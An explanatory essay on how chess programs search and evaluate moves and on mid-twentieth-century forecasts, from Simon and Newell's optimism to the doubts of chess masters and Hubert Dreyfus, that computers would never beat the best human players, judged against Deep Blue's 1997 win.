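# Forecasts by chess masters and philosophers that computers would never beat the best players

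## How a chess program chooses a move, and the 1958 promise that drew the skeptics

For about half a century, from the late 1940s to the 1990s, many strong chess players and some critics of artificial intelligence forecast that computers would never beat the best human players, or not for a very long time. The players mostly argued from their experience of the game, and the critics from a view of what human thinking involves. Deep Blue, a machine IBM built for the purpose, settled the question in May 1997 by winning a six-game match against the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. That result makes the forecasts easy to check, but the skeptics differed in what they denied, and some denied less than later accounts suggest.

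Most of the argument concerned programs that search through possible moves, score the resulting positions, and play toward the best score they can force.

### The game tree and the evaluation function

The program can list every legal move from any position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. Programmers call this branching structure the game tree. One move by one side is a ply, so two plies make a full move. If each position allows b moves and the program looks d plies ahead, the tree ends in b^d positions.

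In chess this number grows very fast. Shannon, the founder of information theory, put b at about 30 in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper on which most early programmers drew. He used counts that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had made from master games. With b at 30, two plies give 900 positions and six plies give 729 million. A whole game of 40 moves a side gives something like 10^120 variations. Shannon reckoned that a machine examining a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His own figures actually give about 10^106 years, but the conclusion is the same.) A program therefore can't play perfectly by searching every variation, and has to stop somewhere and estimate.

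The estimate comes from the evaluation function, a formula that turns countable features of a position into a score. Shannon's example gave each side 200 points for its king, so that losing it outweighed everything else, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, which other pawns cannot easily defend, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score was White's total minus Black's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn (5 − 4 = +1), one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5), and 34 legal moves against 30 (+0.4). The position scores +0.9, a small advantage for White. Shannon offered the weights for pawn weaknesses and mobility as rough guesses, and he warned that any such principle of good play has counterexamples.

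### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A program must allow for the opponent's choices before it can use the score at the end of a line. It does this with minimax, a rule that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on games. The program assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. Shannon illustrated the rule with a tree two plies deep, with three White moves and three Black replies to each. Black's best replies left White with +1, −7 and −6. The table keeps those three results, but the other six scores are invented.

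| White's move | After Black's 1st reply | After Black's 2nd reply | After Black's 3rd reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the highest score, +9, but Black would choose a different reply. White therefore plays A, expecting a score of +1. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the end positions one ply at a time, taking the minimum score where Black is to move and the maximum where White is.

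Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip some of this arithmetic. If the program fills in the table row by row, the first three scores establish that A is worth +1. The first score for B is −7, so Black has a reply that leaves White worse off than A does. White will not play B whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program can skip them. For C, the first score of +5 does not rule the move out, but the second score of −6 does, so the program can skip the last reply. It scores six positions, where plain minimax scores nine, and arrives at the same move with the same value.

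The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because each move would have looked better than the last. The saving is greatest when the strongest move always comes first. In that case, to prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program must examine one good move at each of White's turns and all of Black's replies. With b moves at each turn and an even depth d, that makes b^(d/2) end positions. To prove that White can get no more, it must examine all of White's moves and one good reply to each, which makes another b^(d/2). One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 2·b^(d/2) − 1. That is five positions for the table, and about 54,000 instead of 729 million for Shannon's 30 moves and six plies. Perfect ordering therefore lets a program search roughly twice as deep for the same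 work.

Shannon's paper did not contain alpha-beta pruning. According to *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018), three groups have claimed its discovery, and Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon were the first to publish on it, in 1958. Programmers treated it as a rule of thumb until 1975, when Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that it always returns the minimax value. A program cannot identify the best move before searching, but checks and captures are good guesses to try first. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reported that in Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about six with it. The ideal figure with pruning would be the square root of 38, a little over six, so working programs were getting close to it. On those figures, a computer a thousand times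 faster would search nearly four plies deeper with pruning and fewer than two without it.

Shannon described two approaches to choosing which moves to examine, and they divided the field for decades. A full-width program, his type A, examines every legal move to a fixed depth. He thought it would be slow and weak. At six plies and a very optimistic microsecond per position, it would need more than 16 minutes a move, and it would stop at the sixth ply even in the middle of an exchange of queens, when the score means nothing. (Later programmers called errors caused by a decisive event just past the last ply the horizon effect.) A selective program, his type B, follows only promising moves, above all checks, captures and threats, until the position is quiet. Human masters work more like this. In one of de Groot's experiments, a master considered 44 positions while choosing a move. But a selective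 program may discard a strong move because it looks bad, such as the offer of a piece that the opponent cannot safely take. Shannon preferred type B, though he also advised using more raw calculation than people do, and early programmers followed his preference. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, full-width programs became the stronger kind in the 1970s.

### Ratings and titles

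Forecasts about "master" or "world champion" strength refer to a fairly exact scale. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts that the higher-rated player will score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, where D is the difference between the two players' ratings and a draw counts as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91. Hsu and colleagues placed the average tournament player near 1500, an expert at 2000 and a US national master at 2200. Deep Thought's rating of 2552 was in the lower half of the grandmaster range. Grandmaster is the highest international title, and players keep it for life even if their rating falls. The world champion is whoever won the last title contest, so a computer could in principle be the strongest player in the world without being champion.

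### The forecast

The prediction that provoked many of the skeptics' forecasts came from Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The text was joint work with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, and appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), so the forecast is credited to both men and dated to either year. *Heuristic Problem Solving* predicts that a digital computer will be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, provided the rules allow it to compete (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

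Three other predictions covered the same ten years. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about them. The chess forecast had a deadline of November 1967 and an exception in case the chess authorities barred computers. It set no conditions on the computer's speed or the money available.

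Simon offered modest evidence for his claim. He told his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb like those people use and don't guarantee a right answer. One computer played a decent game of checkers, he said, and several others "know the rudiments of chess." He was persuaded by the method, which he and Newell expected to extend from logic to chess and then to most of what the mind does. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," Simon said. This directly challenged chess players, who believed that intuition separated a master from a calculator. Someone who had read the articles on the RAND chess program described their reaction on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, misdating the speech to 1956: "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess."

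### How the programs of the time played

The laughter was reasonable, given how chess programs played at the time. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played on a six-by-six board without bishops. According to van den Herik, it beat a secretarial assistant who had only just learned the moves, and lost to the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal even though he played without his queen. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM used the full board and played what Newell, Shaw and Simon called two "passable amateur games." Their own program followed in 1958, and they admitted in their description of it that it still contained errors. Comparing all three programs, they called the standard of play mediocre.

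Many of these details come from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that opens with the 1957 forecast. Dreyfus reported that the program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He saw no real improvement since. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," he wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

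The often-repeated story of the ten-year-old needs some care. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply by an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, objected that the program had not been completely debugged and that Dreyfus wrote as if nothing had happened in computer chess after 1960. The objection is fair, since a game lost by an unfinished program in 1960 is weak evidence about what programs could do in 1965, and weaker evidence about what they could ever do. But the losing program was the forecasters' own, and they had based their ten-year forecast on that kind of work. When the ten years ended, the best program was still far from championship strength. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, rated it "at best a class C amateur", which on the American scale means a rating between 1400 and 1599. Under the rating formula, such a player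 would be expected to score about one point in a thousand games against an opponent rated 1,200 points higher.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess describes the programs of 1965, and quoting it as a prophecy changes its meaning. Papert, despite his hostility, carefully separated three assertions in Dreyfus's work: that the field had stagnated, that it could not go far beyond what programs had already achieved, and that there was some limit in principle. A more general version of this division fits most of the skeptics. Some claimed that no program played well at the time, some that no program of this type would ever reach the top because the method had a ceiling, and a few that no machine ever could.

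Each claim needs its own test. A claim about how well programs play now depends on results at the time, so nothing that happened in 1997 can make a true report from 1965 false. A later program can refute the claim that programs of this type have a ceiling, but only if the skeptic has made clear what counts as the same type, including whether the same search on a computer a million times faster qualifies. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade" without asking what greater capacity would do. A single match can refute the claim that no machine can ever play well if the claim is about winning, but not if it is about understanding the game.

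The forecasts can be judged against May 1997, when a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. That match disproved any forecast that a computer would never win. Simon and Newell's prediction was still unfulfilled as worded, because the title was not at stake. On the looser reading, that a computer would beat the champion, their date was almost thirty years too early. A chess master who had replied in 1958 only that ten years was too short would have been right.

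## What chess masters forecast from 1948 to 1968

Chess masters were joking about electronic opponents years before Simon gave his speech. In *Chess and Computers*, the chess historian Edward Winter gathers many of their remarks from old magazines and books. The collection includes only remarks that reached print and that he or his readers later noticed, so it is a poor guide to what most masters believed. It shows, however, that the masters who spoke up disagreed with each other.

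### Early remarks, 1948 to 1960

In *Relax with Chess* (1948), the American master and author Fred Reinfeld answered a challenge from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had reportedly defied anyone to name a capacity of the human brain that he could not duplicate electronically. Reinfeld replied that Wiener apparently had no device that could find the twentieth move of a game Savielly Tartakower won in 1935, though he allowed that people might one day read a book called "Robot's 1000 Best Games". Winter reports that computers now find Tartakower's move instantly. An item in *Chess Review* for December 1949 called it fascinating to speculate on whether a machine "could ever defeat a Botvinnik", referring to Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet player who had become world champion in 1948.

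Some of the early doubt was about publicity claims more than about the machines themselves. In January 1952 the British master Harry Golombek described the CRC-102, a 500-pound computer priced at $80,000, in the *British Chess Magazine*. One of its designers claimed it could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, who ran a rival firm, offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over twenty games without help from his own computer. The owners declined, citing the "urgency for this machine in the defence effort".

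Time's *Surprise & Confusion*, a report on the 1960 title match between Botvinnik and the young Mikhail Tal, treated the clash of their personalities as evidence that a machine was unlikely to beat the human mind. Reinfeld wrote that year that chess might become a contest of pure logic and precision once only computers played it. He thought that would be dull, because people enjoy the mistakes.

### Euwe and Botvinnik

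According to the Dutch journalist Max Pam's *De schaakcomputer* (1981), Max Euwe of the Netherlands, a mathematician and world champion from 1935 to 1937, opened the first IBM chess tournament in 1961 by telling the players that a computer could now play by the rules. He did not expect that anyone would ever develop a program strong enough to hold its own against a grandmaster. He said that a player needed inventiveness and creativity, which were hard to define and which computers lacked.

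Pam wrote this twenty years after the speech, and he made mistakes elsewhere in the article, such as naming the wrong opponent for a game that David Bronstein played in 1975, so Euwe's exact words are uncertain. Euwe's general view is more certain, because Pam treated him as the leading pessimist in a long-running disagreement.

Despite his doubts, Euwe led a team in the 1960s that tried to write a program that played in a human style. The team worked for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and included the psychologist Adriaan de Groot and the mathematician Claude Berge. Van den Herik describes the chess program as a first step toward automatic translation between languages. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Max Euwe* page, the team made progress on the middle of the game but never completed a program, and van den Herik says that the project ended in two dissenting opinions.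 In about 1970 Euwe beat Chess 3, which had just won the first United States computer championship, in a fast game of 38 moves. He had little reason by then to revise his forecast. The forecast proved wrong in 1988, when the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen lost a tournament game to Deep Thought.

Botvinnik took the opposite view. He was an electrical engineer as well as a chess player, and he held the world title, with two short interruptions, from 1948 to 1963. An interviewer quoted in the magazine *CHESS* in January 1962 asked him how many years it would take for computer chess to become a serious factor. Botvinnik gave no number but said the time when a machine would begin to play was "not far off". He presumably meant play well, since several programs could already play legal games. In July 1968 he told an audience of 400 in Vladimir, Russia, that a machine's success at chess might rank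 not far below the discovery of fire. He expected it to make the game more popular, because young people would have to study chess as well as programming.

Botvinnik set out his reasons in a book on a chess algorithm, published in Russian in 1968 and in English in 1970. In the passage Pam quotes, he urged programmers to give up the "nonsense" of incomprehensible laws, wonders of the mind and so-called creativity. He assumed that objective laws govern chess, and that people could discover them and find out how a grandmaster thinks. Even children use these laws, he argued. Bobby Fischer was United States champion at fourteen, and Samuel Reshevsky gave exhibitions against many opponents at once as a small boy.

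The example of the children supports less than Botvinnik wanted. It suggests that a player can follow the laws of good chess without being able to state them, but a programmer in the 1960s had to state them. Pam reports that when designers asked strong players for advice, the players had great difficulty putting their thinking into words. Botvinnik had also rejected both of Shannon's approaches, the full-width and the selective, in favor of imitating a grandmaster's thinking. By 1981 he had worked on his own program, Pioneer, for about fifteen years without showing it in public. Van den Herik concludes that Botvinnik's ideas were good for artificial intelligence but did little for playing strength.

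Although their forecasts differed, Euwe and Botvinnik both assumed that a machine would have to do what a grandmaster does. Euwe concluded that it would fail, while Botvinnik concluded that someone had to work out what grandmasters do. Yet according to the Chess Programming Wiki, Botvinnik advised the Soviet team whose program beat an American one in a 1967 match, and that program used full-width search.

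*Mikhail Botvinnik*, a page from the museum of the international chess federation (FIDE), dates Botvinnik's work on an "electronic grandmaster" from the loss of his title in 1963, but he had already published the article *Men and Machines at the Chessboard* in 1961. Pam mentions malicious gossip that he hoped to beat his successors by machine. But Pam also thought that players in general had an interest in the pessimists being right, because they owed much of their standing to the popular idea that chess talent is a mysterious kind of genius. Such motives are a reason to examine the arguments on both sides closely, but they don't refute any of them.

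### Moscow television and *The Personality of Chess*, 1963

Early in 1963, or shortly before, three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. P. H. Clarke summarized the program in the *British Chess Magazine* for April 1963, and Winter reprints the passage. Clarke gave each speaker only about a sentence, so their reasoning survives only in outline.

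Vasily Smyslov, who had been world champion in 1957 and 1958, said that a machine could not play chess better than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. One weakness of the comparison is that listeners judge music, whereas checkmate wins a chess game whether or not the player has imagination. Smyslov's conclusion follows only if no amount of calculation can make up for missing imagination, and Clarke's summary contains no argument for that. In 2004 Smyslov conceded that the computer could outdo anyone.

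Yuri Averbakh expected scientists to design a machine in about 35 years, or around 1998, that could compete with masters and even grandmasters. He thought it would have many advantages over a human player. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, earned the title of US master in 1983, and the grandmaster Larsen lost to Deep Thought in 1988. Averbakh's estimate was therefore about ten years too late for grandmasters. He did not say when, or whether, a machine would beat the champion.

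Bronstein supposed that by 2000 there would be separate championships for men and machines. This came true early, with the first world computer championship in Stockholm in 1974. The forecast implies very little about playing strength, since either side could be better under separate titles. Bronstein had direct experience of how weak the programs were. According to Chessengeria's *Moscow 1963 Grandmaster vs Computer*, an article on a chess website, he agreed to play a computer without his queen in 1963. Averbakh was forecasting 35 years ahead at a time when such a handicap seemed sensible.

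In *The Personality of Chess* (1963), the American master I. A. Horowitz and his co-author P. L. Rothenberg had no doubt that a well-equipped robot would one day play "a highly skillful game". But they thought people would probably keep the world championship "for centuries to come", unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain".

Horowitz and Rothenberg's forecast holds up when quoted with its condition, though a quotation that stops at the centuries makes it look like one of the worst predictions on record. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, 200 times the speed that Shannon had called very optimistic in 1950. By the standards of 1963 it was surely a fantastic superspeed electronic brain. The condition also makes the forecast rather safe, since Horowitz and Rothenberg did not say how fast such a machine had to be or when it might appear. Still, they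 identified speed as the thing that could prove them wrong, which neither Euwe nor Smyslov did.

### Pachman's 10,000 years

Luděk Pachman, a Czechoslovak grandmaster and well-known author, offered the most detailed argument in the 1963 edition of *Modern Chess Strategy*. The blog post *Pachman on the Cybernetic Machine* (2014) and BDG World's *Expert Opinion* (1994) transcribe his argument with the same figures. Pachman must have written the passage in 1956 or later, because it uses a chess problem that a Soviet magazine printed that year.

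Pachman thought a machine could play either by examining all possible variations or by learning the principles of strategy and tactics. He rejected the first method because it would take too long. If the machine had to calculate "only seven moves in advance" with thirty alternatives in each position, he wrote, "it would need 10,000 years to select the right move!"

"Seven moves" is ambiguous. It can mean seven plies, which give 30^7, or about 22 billion, final positions. In ordinary chess usage it means seven moves by each side, or fourteen plies, and 30^14 is about 4.8 × 10^20. Ten thousand years is about 3.2 × 10^11 seconds. Dividing the positions by the seconds gives the speed that each reading requires:

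- For seven plies, the machine would examine one position every 14 seconds, which is a pace for someone working with pencil and paper.
- For fourteen plies, it would examine about 1.5 billion positions a second, more than seven times Deep Blue's speed.

No computer in 1963 came close to either figure. Pachman's example rules out the seven-ply reading. He reported that a Soviet machine had needed twelve minutes to solve a mate-in-three problem that he had solved in one minute. At one position every 14 seconds, the machine would have examined about fifty positions in that time. In the problem, White has three pawns ready to promote, each to any of four pieces, so there are at least twelve possible first moves, and fifty positions could not cover every variation.

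The next table shows how long the calculation takes at three speeds. The lowest, 100 positions a second, is a rough estimate for a slow program of the period. The last column assumes best-case alpha-beta pruning, which leaves about 4.4 × 10^10 final positions at fourteen plies.

| Positions per second | 7 plies, all variations | 14 plies, all variations | 14 plies, best-case alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
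| 100 | 7 years | 150 billion years | 14 years |
| 1 million (Shannon's optimistic figure) | 6 hours | 15 million years | 12 hours |
| 200 million (Deep Blue) | 2 minutes | 76,000 years | under 4 minutes |

On the ordinary reading, then, Pachman understated the difficulty. No machine in 1963 could have examined every variation to fourteen plies, and Deep Blue could not have done it either. But he was wrong to suppose that a machine had to examine them all. Pruning, already described in print by 1963, made that unnecessary.

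The best case assumes perfect move ordering. With the worst ordering, Deep Blue would again need 76,000 years. Working programs came much closer to the best case. Deep Thought's search grew about sixfold with each ply, and at that rate a fourteen-ply search covers about 7.8 × 10^10 positions, which would take Deep Blue six and a half minutes.

Pachman's objection to teaching a machine the principles of chess was philosophical. He granted that the principles of strategy and tactics have a logical form and that a machine can carry out logical operations. Soviet programmers had tried to teach a program these principles, and an average player had beaten it. Pachman explained the result by saying that chess goes beyond logic into "dialectics", an activity that is "reserved for the human brain and will always remain so." His evidence for this claim about every possible machine was one weak program.

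Pachman seems to have meant that a player must weigh conflicting considerations, and that no rule determines which should take priority. Shannon had conceded as much about his own scoring rules. But a program does not need a principle that holds in every position, because its search checks whether the evaluation function's score is still right after the opponent's best replies. Pachman rejected calculation and principles separately, but Shannon's design already combined them, as did the programs that eventually beat grandmasters. Pachman remained interested in the subject and co-wrote the 1986 book *Computer Chess*.

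### De Groot on what a master sees

De Groot, whose studies of chess players had supplied Shannon with data, gave the argument from intuition a firmer basis than Euwe or Smyslov did. In one experiment described by Pam, he showed players a position for five or ten seconds, removed the pieces, and asked the players to set them up again. Euwe looked for five seconds, replaced every piece correctly, and at once named the winning move. De Groot, who rated himself a weak master, put one pawn on the wrong square and chose a losing move. A strong club player misplaced three pieces and forgot a bishop. An unpractised player placed five pieces correctly.

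The strongest player had therefore taken in most of what mattered before he could have calculated much. De Groot told Pam in 1981 that people rank creativity as the highest mental ability and perception as the lowest, since animals perceive as well as humans do. He thought the order of difficulty for a programmer was the reverse, and that the hardest thing to program would be what a master sees in five seconds.

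In *Intuition in Chess* (1986), which came later than the other forecasts in this section, de Groot argued that a computer could never beat the world champion. According to van den Herik, he defined intuition as having judgments or making decisions "in a manner that cannot be made explicit". He held that intuition is essential to being a grandmaster or world champion, and that it can't be programmed because it can't be made explicit.

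The experiment is good evidence about how human masters play, but the forecast also assumes that a machine can beat the champion only if it has his abilities. De Groot's results don't test that assumption, because all his subjects were people. A machine without a master's perception could still find the master's move, or a better one, by examining millions of positions that the master never considers. Deep Blue did this well enough to win the match in 1997.

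### Fischer in 1968

By the late 1960s some chess writers assumed that a computer would one day challenge the world champion. After a Moscow program beat one from Stanford, J. S. Battell joked in *Chess Review* for June 1967 that a future champion who played a computer would want a referee to make sure no human was secretly choosing its moves. He was alluding to the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside.

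A reader of Fischer's column in *Boys' Life* asked about the chance of a computer reaching grandmaster strength and possibly becoming champion. Fischer, who would become world champion in 1972, had never played a computer, but he answered in his August 1968 column that he thought one could eventually become champion. "After all," he wrote, "it can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon." He hoped it would not happen in his lifetime.

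Fischer followed this with a game that the MIT program Mac Hack had won against a human opponent, whose play he called a disgrace to the human race. He criticized the program's third and eighth moves but did not treat its weaknesses as permanent. He praised the finish, in which it gave up its queen on move 20 and mated on move 21.

His comparison with the moon landing treats the championship as a matter of engineering effort and leaves out intuition. It was a poor guide to timing. Astronauts landed less than a year later, while a computer took nearly 29 years to beat the champion. The test is loose, though, because far more money and labor went into the moon landing. Fischer gave no date for the chess machine, and he lived until 2008, long enough to see his hope disappointed.

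### Forecasts and outcomes

| Who and when | Forecast | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euwe, 1961 | No program will ever hold its own against a grandmaster | Computers lack inventiveness and creativity | Wrong by 1988 |
| Botvinnik, 1962 and 1968 | A machine will play successfully; no date | People can discover the laws of chess | Right, though search succeeded where his own method did not |
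| Smyslov, 1963 | A machine cannot play better than a man | Chess, like music, needs human fantasy | Wrong by 1997 |
| Averbakh, 1963 | Machines will compete with grandmasters in about 35 years | Machines will have many advantages | Right, and about ten years too cautious |
| Bronstein, 1963 | Separate championships by 2000 | None recorded | Right from 1974 |
| Horowitz and Rothenberg, 1963 | People will probably keep the title for centuries, without a superspeed computer | Speed of computers | Not refuted, because the condition failed |
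| Pachman, 1963 | Chess will always be beyond even the most perfect machine | Too many variations; chess goes beyond logic | Wrong by 1997 |
| Fischer, 1968 | A computer can eventually become champion; no date | Easier than reaching the moon | Right about strength, though no computer has held the title |
| De Groot, 1986 | A computer can never beat the world champion | Nobody can program intuition | Wrong in 1997 |

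## Hubert Dreyfus's argument that chess resists programming, 1965 to 1972

Euwe and Smyslov said that machines lacked creativity or imagination, but gave few other reasons. Dreyfus tried to identify the point in choosing a move at which a person does something a program cannot. His 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) revised the argument and added evidence from a newer program and from studies of chess players.

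In outline, he argued as follows:

1. A program can look for a good move only by working through explicit alternatives.
2. The alternatives multiply so quickly that no program can follow all of them far enough to judge them.
3. The program therefore needs rules that tell it which moves to ignore.
4. Strong players know what to ignore, but they know it from an awareness of the whole board, and that awareness does not consist of such rules.
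5. Any rules that a programmer writes will therefore either throw out moves that a master would find or leave too many moves to examine.

Simon would have accepted the first three steps. Shannon had already calculated how fast the alternatives multiply, and Simon called the rules heuristics. Simon and Dreyfus disagreed about where a master's selectivity comes from. Simon believed that masters also follow heuristics, and that researchers could discover these and build them into a program.

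### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus took his main example from Newell and Simon's protocols, which are transcripts of people thinking aloud while they solve a problem. One chess player said, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," and then worked out that if he advanced a pawn and the opposing bishop retreated, he could give check with his queen and capture the rook.

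Dreyfus called the first part of the player's report zeroing in and the second part counting out. The player first notices the rook, without reporting that he checked the opponent's pieces in turn. He then thinks through the possibilities one by one. Dreyfus thought a piece-by-piece check was impossible, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions in analyzing a move, and this player still had many to consider after he saw the rook.

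The rook is a poor example of something a program can't find. The estimate of 100 refers to positions that a player examines while thinking ahead, and seeing whether a piece has a defender doesn't require thinking ahead. The opponent has at most 16 pieces, each with at most 15 possible defenders, so a program can find every undefended piece with no more than 240 checks of the current position. Dreyfus counted each check as one of the player's 100 positions. His argument is stronger for vaguer judgments, and he gave examples of those too, such as a player's feeling that the opponent "looks weak over here."

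To explain such judgments, Dreyfus borrowed the psychologist William James's idea of the fringes of consciousness. People often notice the ticking of a clock only when it stops, so they must have been marginally aware of it before. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had added that this marginal awareness changes how we see whatever we are looking at. Someone who knows a house well sees its front as thicker than a facade because he is dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over a chessboard similarly make one area look promising or dangerous, though the player never lists them.

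Simon could answer that the player had searched for the rook unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, the player should let it run until the best move comes to him, and has no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting. If it is inaccurate, he gains nothing by doing the same thing consciously. In 1972 Dreyfus admitted that this was not a proof, but he thought it put the burden of proof on those who believed in unconscious counting.

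The dilemma works only if the two stages are the same process, and they could easily be different. A quick first stage might pick out a few moves without being able to compare them, and a slower search might then compare them. Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, which had entered several tournaments by then, worked in roughly this way. Its "plausible move generator" followed rules to select the moves worth examining, and its search followed rules to examine them.

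Dreyfus also drew new evidence from Mac Hack for his 1972 book. In a difficult tournament position, the program once spent 15 minutes considering 26,000 alternatives, whereas a human player can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus acknowledged that the program found an excellent move, though he thought a master might have found a better one. He inferred from the difference between the two numbers that people must be doing something other than considering alternatives.

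The inference is reasonable, but it concerns how people play. The example gives no reason to think a program has to play as people do, since this program found an excellent move without doing so.

The other new evidence came from de Groot's tests of how well players could rebuild a position after seeing it for a few seconds, which Dreyfus knew from Newell and Simon's account. The chess master Eliot Hearst explained in *Psychology Today* in 1967 that a master seems to perceive a position in large units, such as a pawn structure or a group of cooperating pieces. When a master makes a mistake in rebuilding a position, he often puts a piece on a square that would be very desirable in that type of position. This suggests that he remembers the type of position more than a list of pieces and squares.

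Newell and Simon could not see which feature of a position had led one of de Groot's subjects to call it "won" for White. They wrote that work on chess programs had so far shed little light on concepts of this sort. Dreyfus thought this admission should have made them more pessimistic about a mechanical chess master. He could also quote de Groot, who had said in 1964 that he had little hope of much better programs.

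### The trouble with rules of relevance

Dreyfus thought programmers already had reason to doubt that heuristics could replace zeroing in. In 1955 Newell had considered how a program should handle queen sacrifices, which are usually terrible moves but occasionally brilliant. A program would waste most of its time if it always examined them, but would miss real opportunities if it never did. Newell suggested examining them occasionally, at random. Dreyfus objected that a program should examine them when the position makes a sacrifice relevant, and that no one had found rules for recognizing such positions.

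Dreyfus's second argument in the 1965 paper doesn't depend on what players report about themselves. He asked what it would take to define "danger" for a program. Whether a piece is in danger depends on whether it has a defender, on the value of the attacking piece, and on whether the capture would uncover a check or allow a forced mate. It also depends on who is ahead, who is attacking, and what stage the game has reached. Some of these things depend on which pieces are in danger, so a complete definition would be circular, and a program that used it would not be able to play at all. The programmer would have to stop early and accept a crude definition, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had done when they worked out the exchanges on each square as if there were no pins or discovered attacks.

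Dreyfus thought that people avoid both outcomes because they make their idea of danger only as precise as the decision requires. He called this ability ambiguity tolerance and believed that no digital computer could have it.

Minimax search avoids the loop in another way. It also makes the value of a position depend on the values of the positions that can follow it, but each step leaves one ply fewer to look ahead. After the last ply, the evaluation function supplies a score and the process stops.

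The program then finds many kinds of danger without having a definition of them. Suppose a Black bishop defends a Black knight, but a White queen pins the bishop to its king, so the bishop can't legally recapture if the knight is taken. By a simple count of defenders, the knight is safe from White's rook. A program that looks two plies ahead tries the capture and lists Black's legal replies. The list doesn't include the bishop's recapture, so the program calculates that White wins a knight, without using any rule about pins.

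Dreyfus was right that the evaluation at the end of the search would be crude. But his conclusion that "the machine's play will be crude" does not follow, because the search corrects some of the errors in the evaluation, and a deeper search usually corrects more.

In 1972 Dreyfus added that no program was even designed to use the history of the game it was playing. Programs treated each move "as if it were an isolated chess problem found in a book," whereas a human player sees a move as one step in a developing pattern. He argued that storing everything that had happened to each piece would give a program more data than it could handle, and that programs had no long-range strategy for selecting what to keep.

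Programs and people do differ in this way, but the difference is a weaker reason to expect bad moves. Under the rules of chess, the best move depends on the present position and a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved and whether the position has occurred before. A program that starts afresh repeats some work and misses clues about its opponent's habits, but it still has the information it needs to find a good move.

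### Chess among four kinds of task

Both works end by dividing intelligent activity into four kinds, according to how much of it a digital computer could take over. Dreyfus changed the order between 1965 and 1972, so his names for the kinds are less confusing than his numbers. The table follows the 1972 version.

| Kind of activity | Example from games | Other examples | Method that suits it | Prospects on a digital computer |
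|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | "Geography," in which each player names a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Word-by-word translation | Learned associations, or trial and error | Good |
| Simple formal | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Reading a typed page | A fixed procedure, or counting out every line | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go | Proving theorems for which no mechanical procedure exists | Intuition about the whole, then detailed counting out | Partial |
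| Nonformal | Riddles | Translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | Understanding in context, or insight | None |

Dreyfus granted that a program could in principle decide chess by working through every line, as it can in tic-tac-toe. In practice there are too many lines, so programmers copy human methods, such as judging a position as a whole. He believed that these methods work only for someone who already has a sense of what is relevant. Programmers who copied them would therefore bring into chess the problems that make everyday language hard to program.

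Dreyfus became more careful about what his argument implied. The summary of the 1965 paper says that significant progress with the complex formal and nonformal kinds of activity must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," and that the human brain is the only existing prototype. In 1972 Dreyfus called it "an empirical question" how far heuristic programming could go in tasks like chess before it needed human abilities, though he still thought it was bound to run into difficulties sooner or later.

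Checkers was hard to place in Dreyfus's scheme from the beginning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, chose moves by looking ahead along a tree of possible moves and scoring the results. Dreyfus said in 1965 that the program neither simulated human thinking nor used heuristic search. He explained that checkers allows this approach because captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program can look as many as twenty moves ahead. He therefore grouped checkers with nim among the simple formal games. His 1972 table lists tic-tac-toe instead of checkers, and the text cites Samuel's program as an example of how heuristics can work "to some extent" in complex formal games, which include chess.

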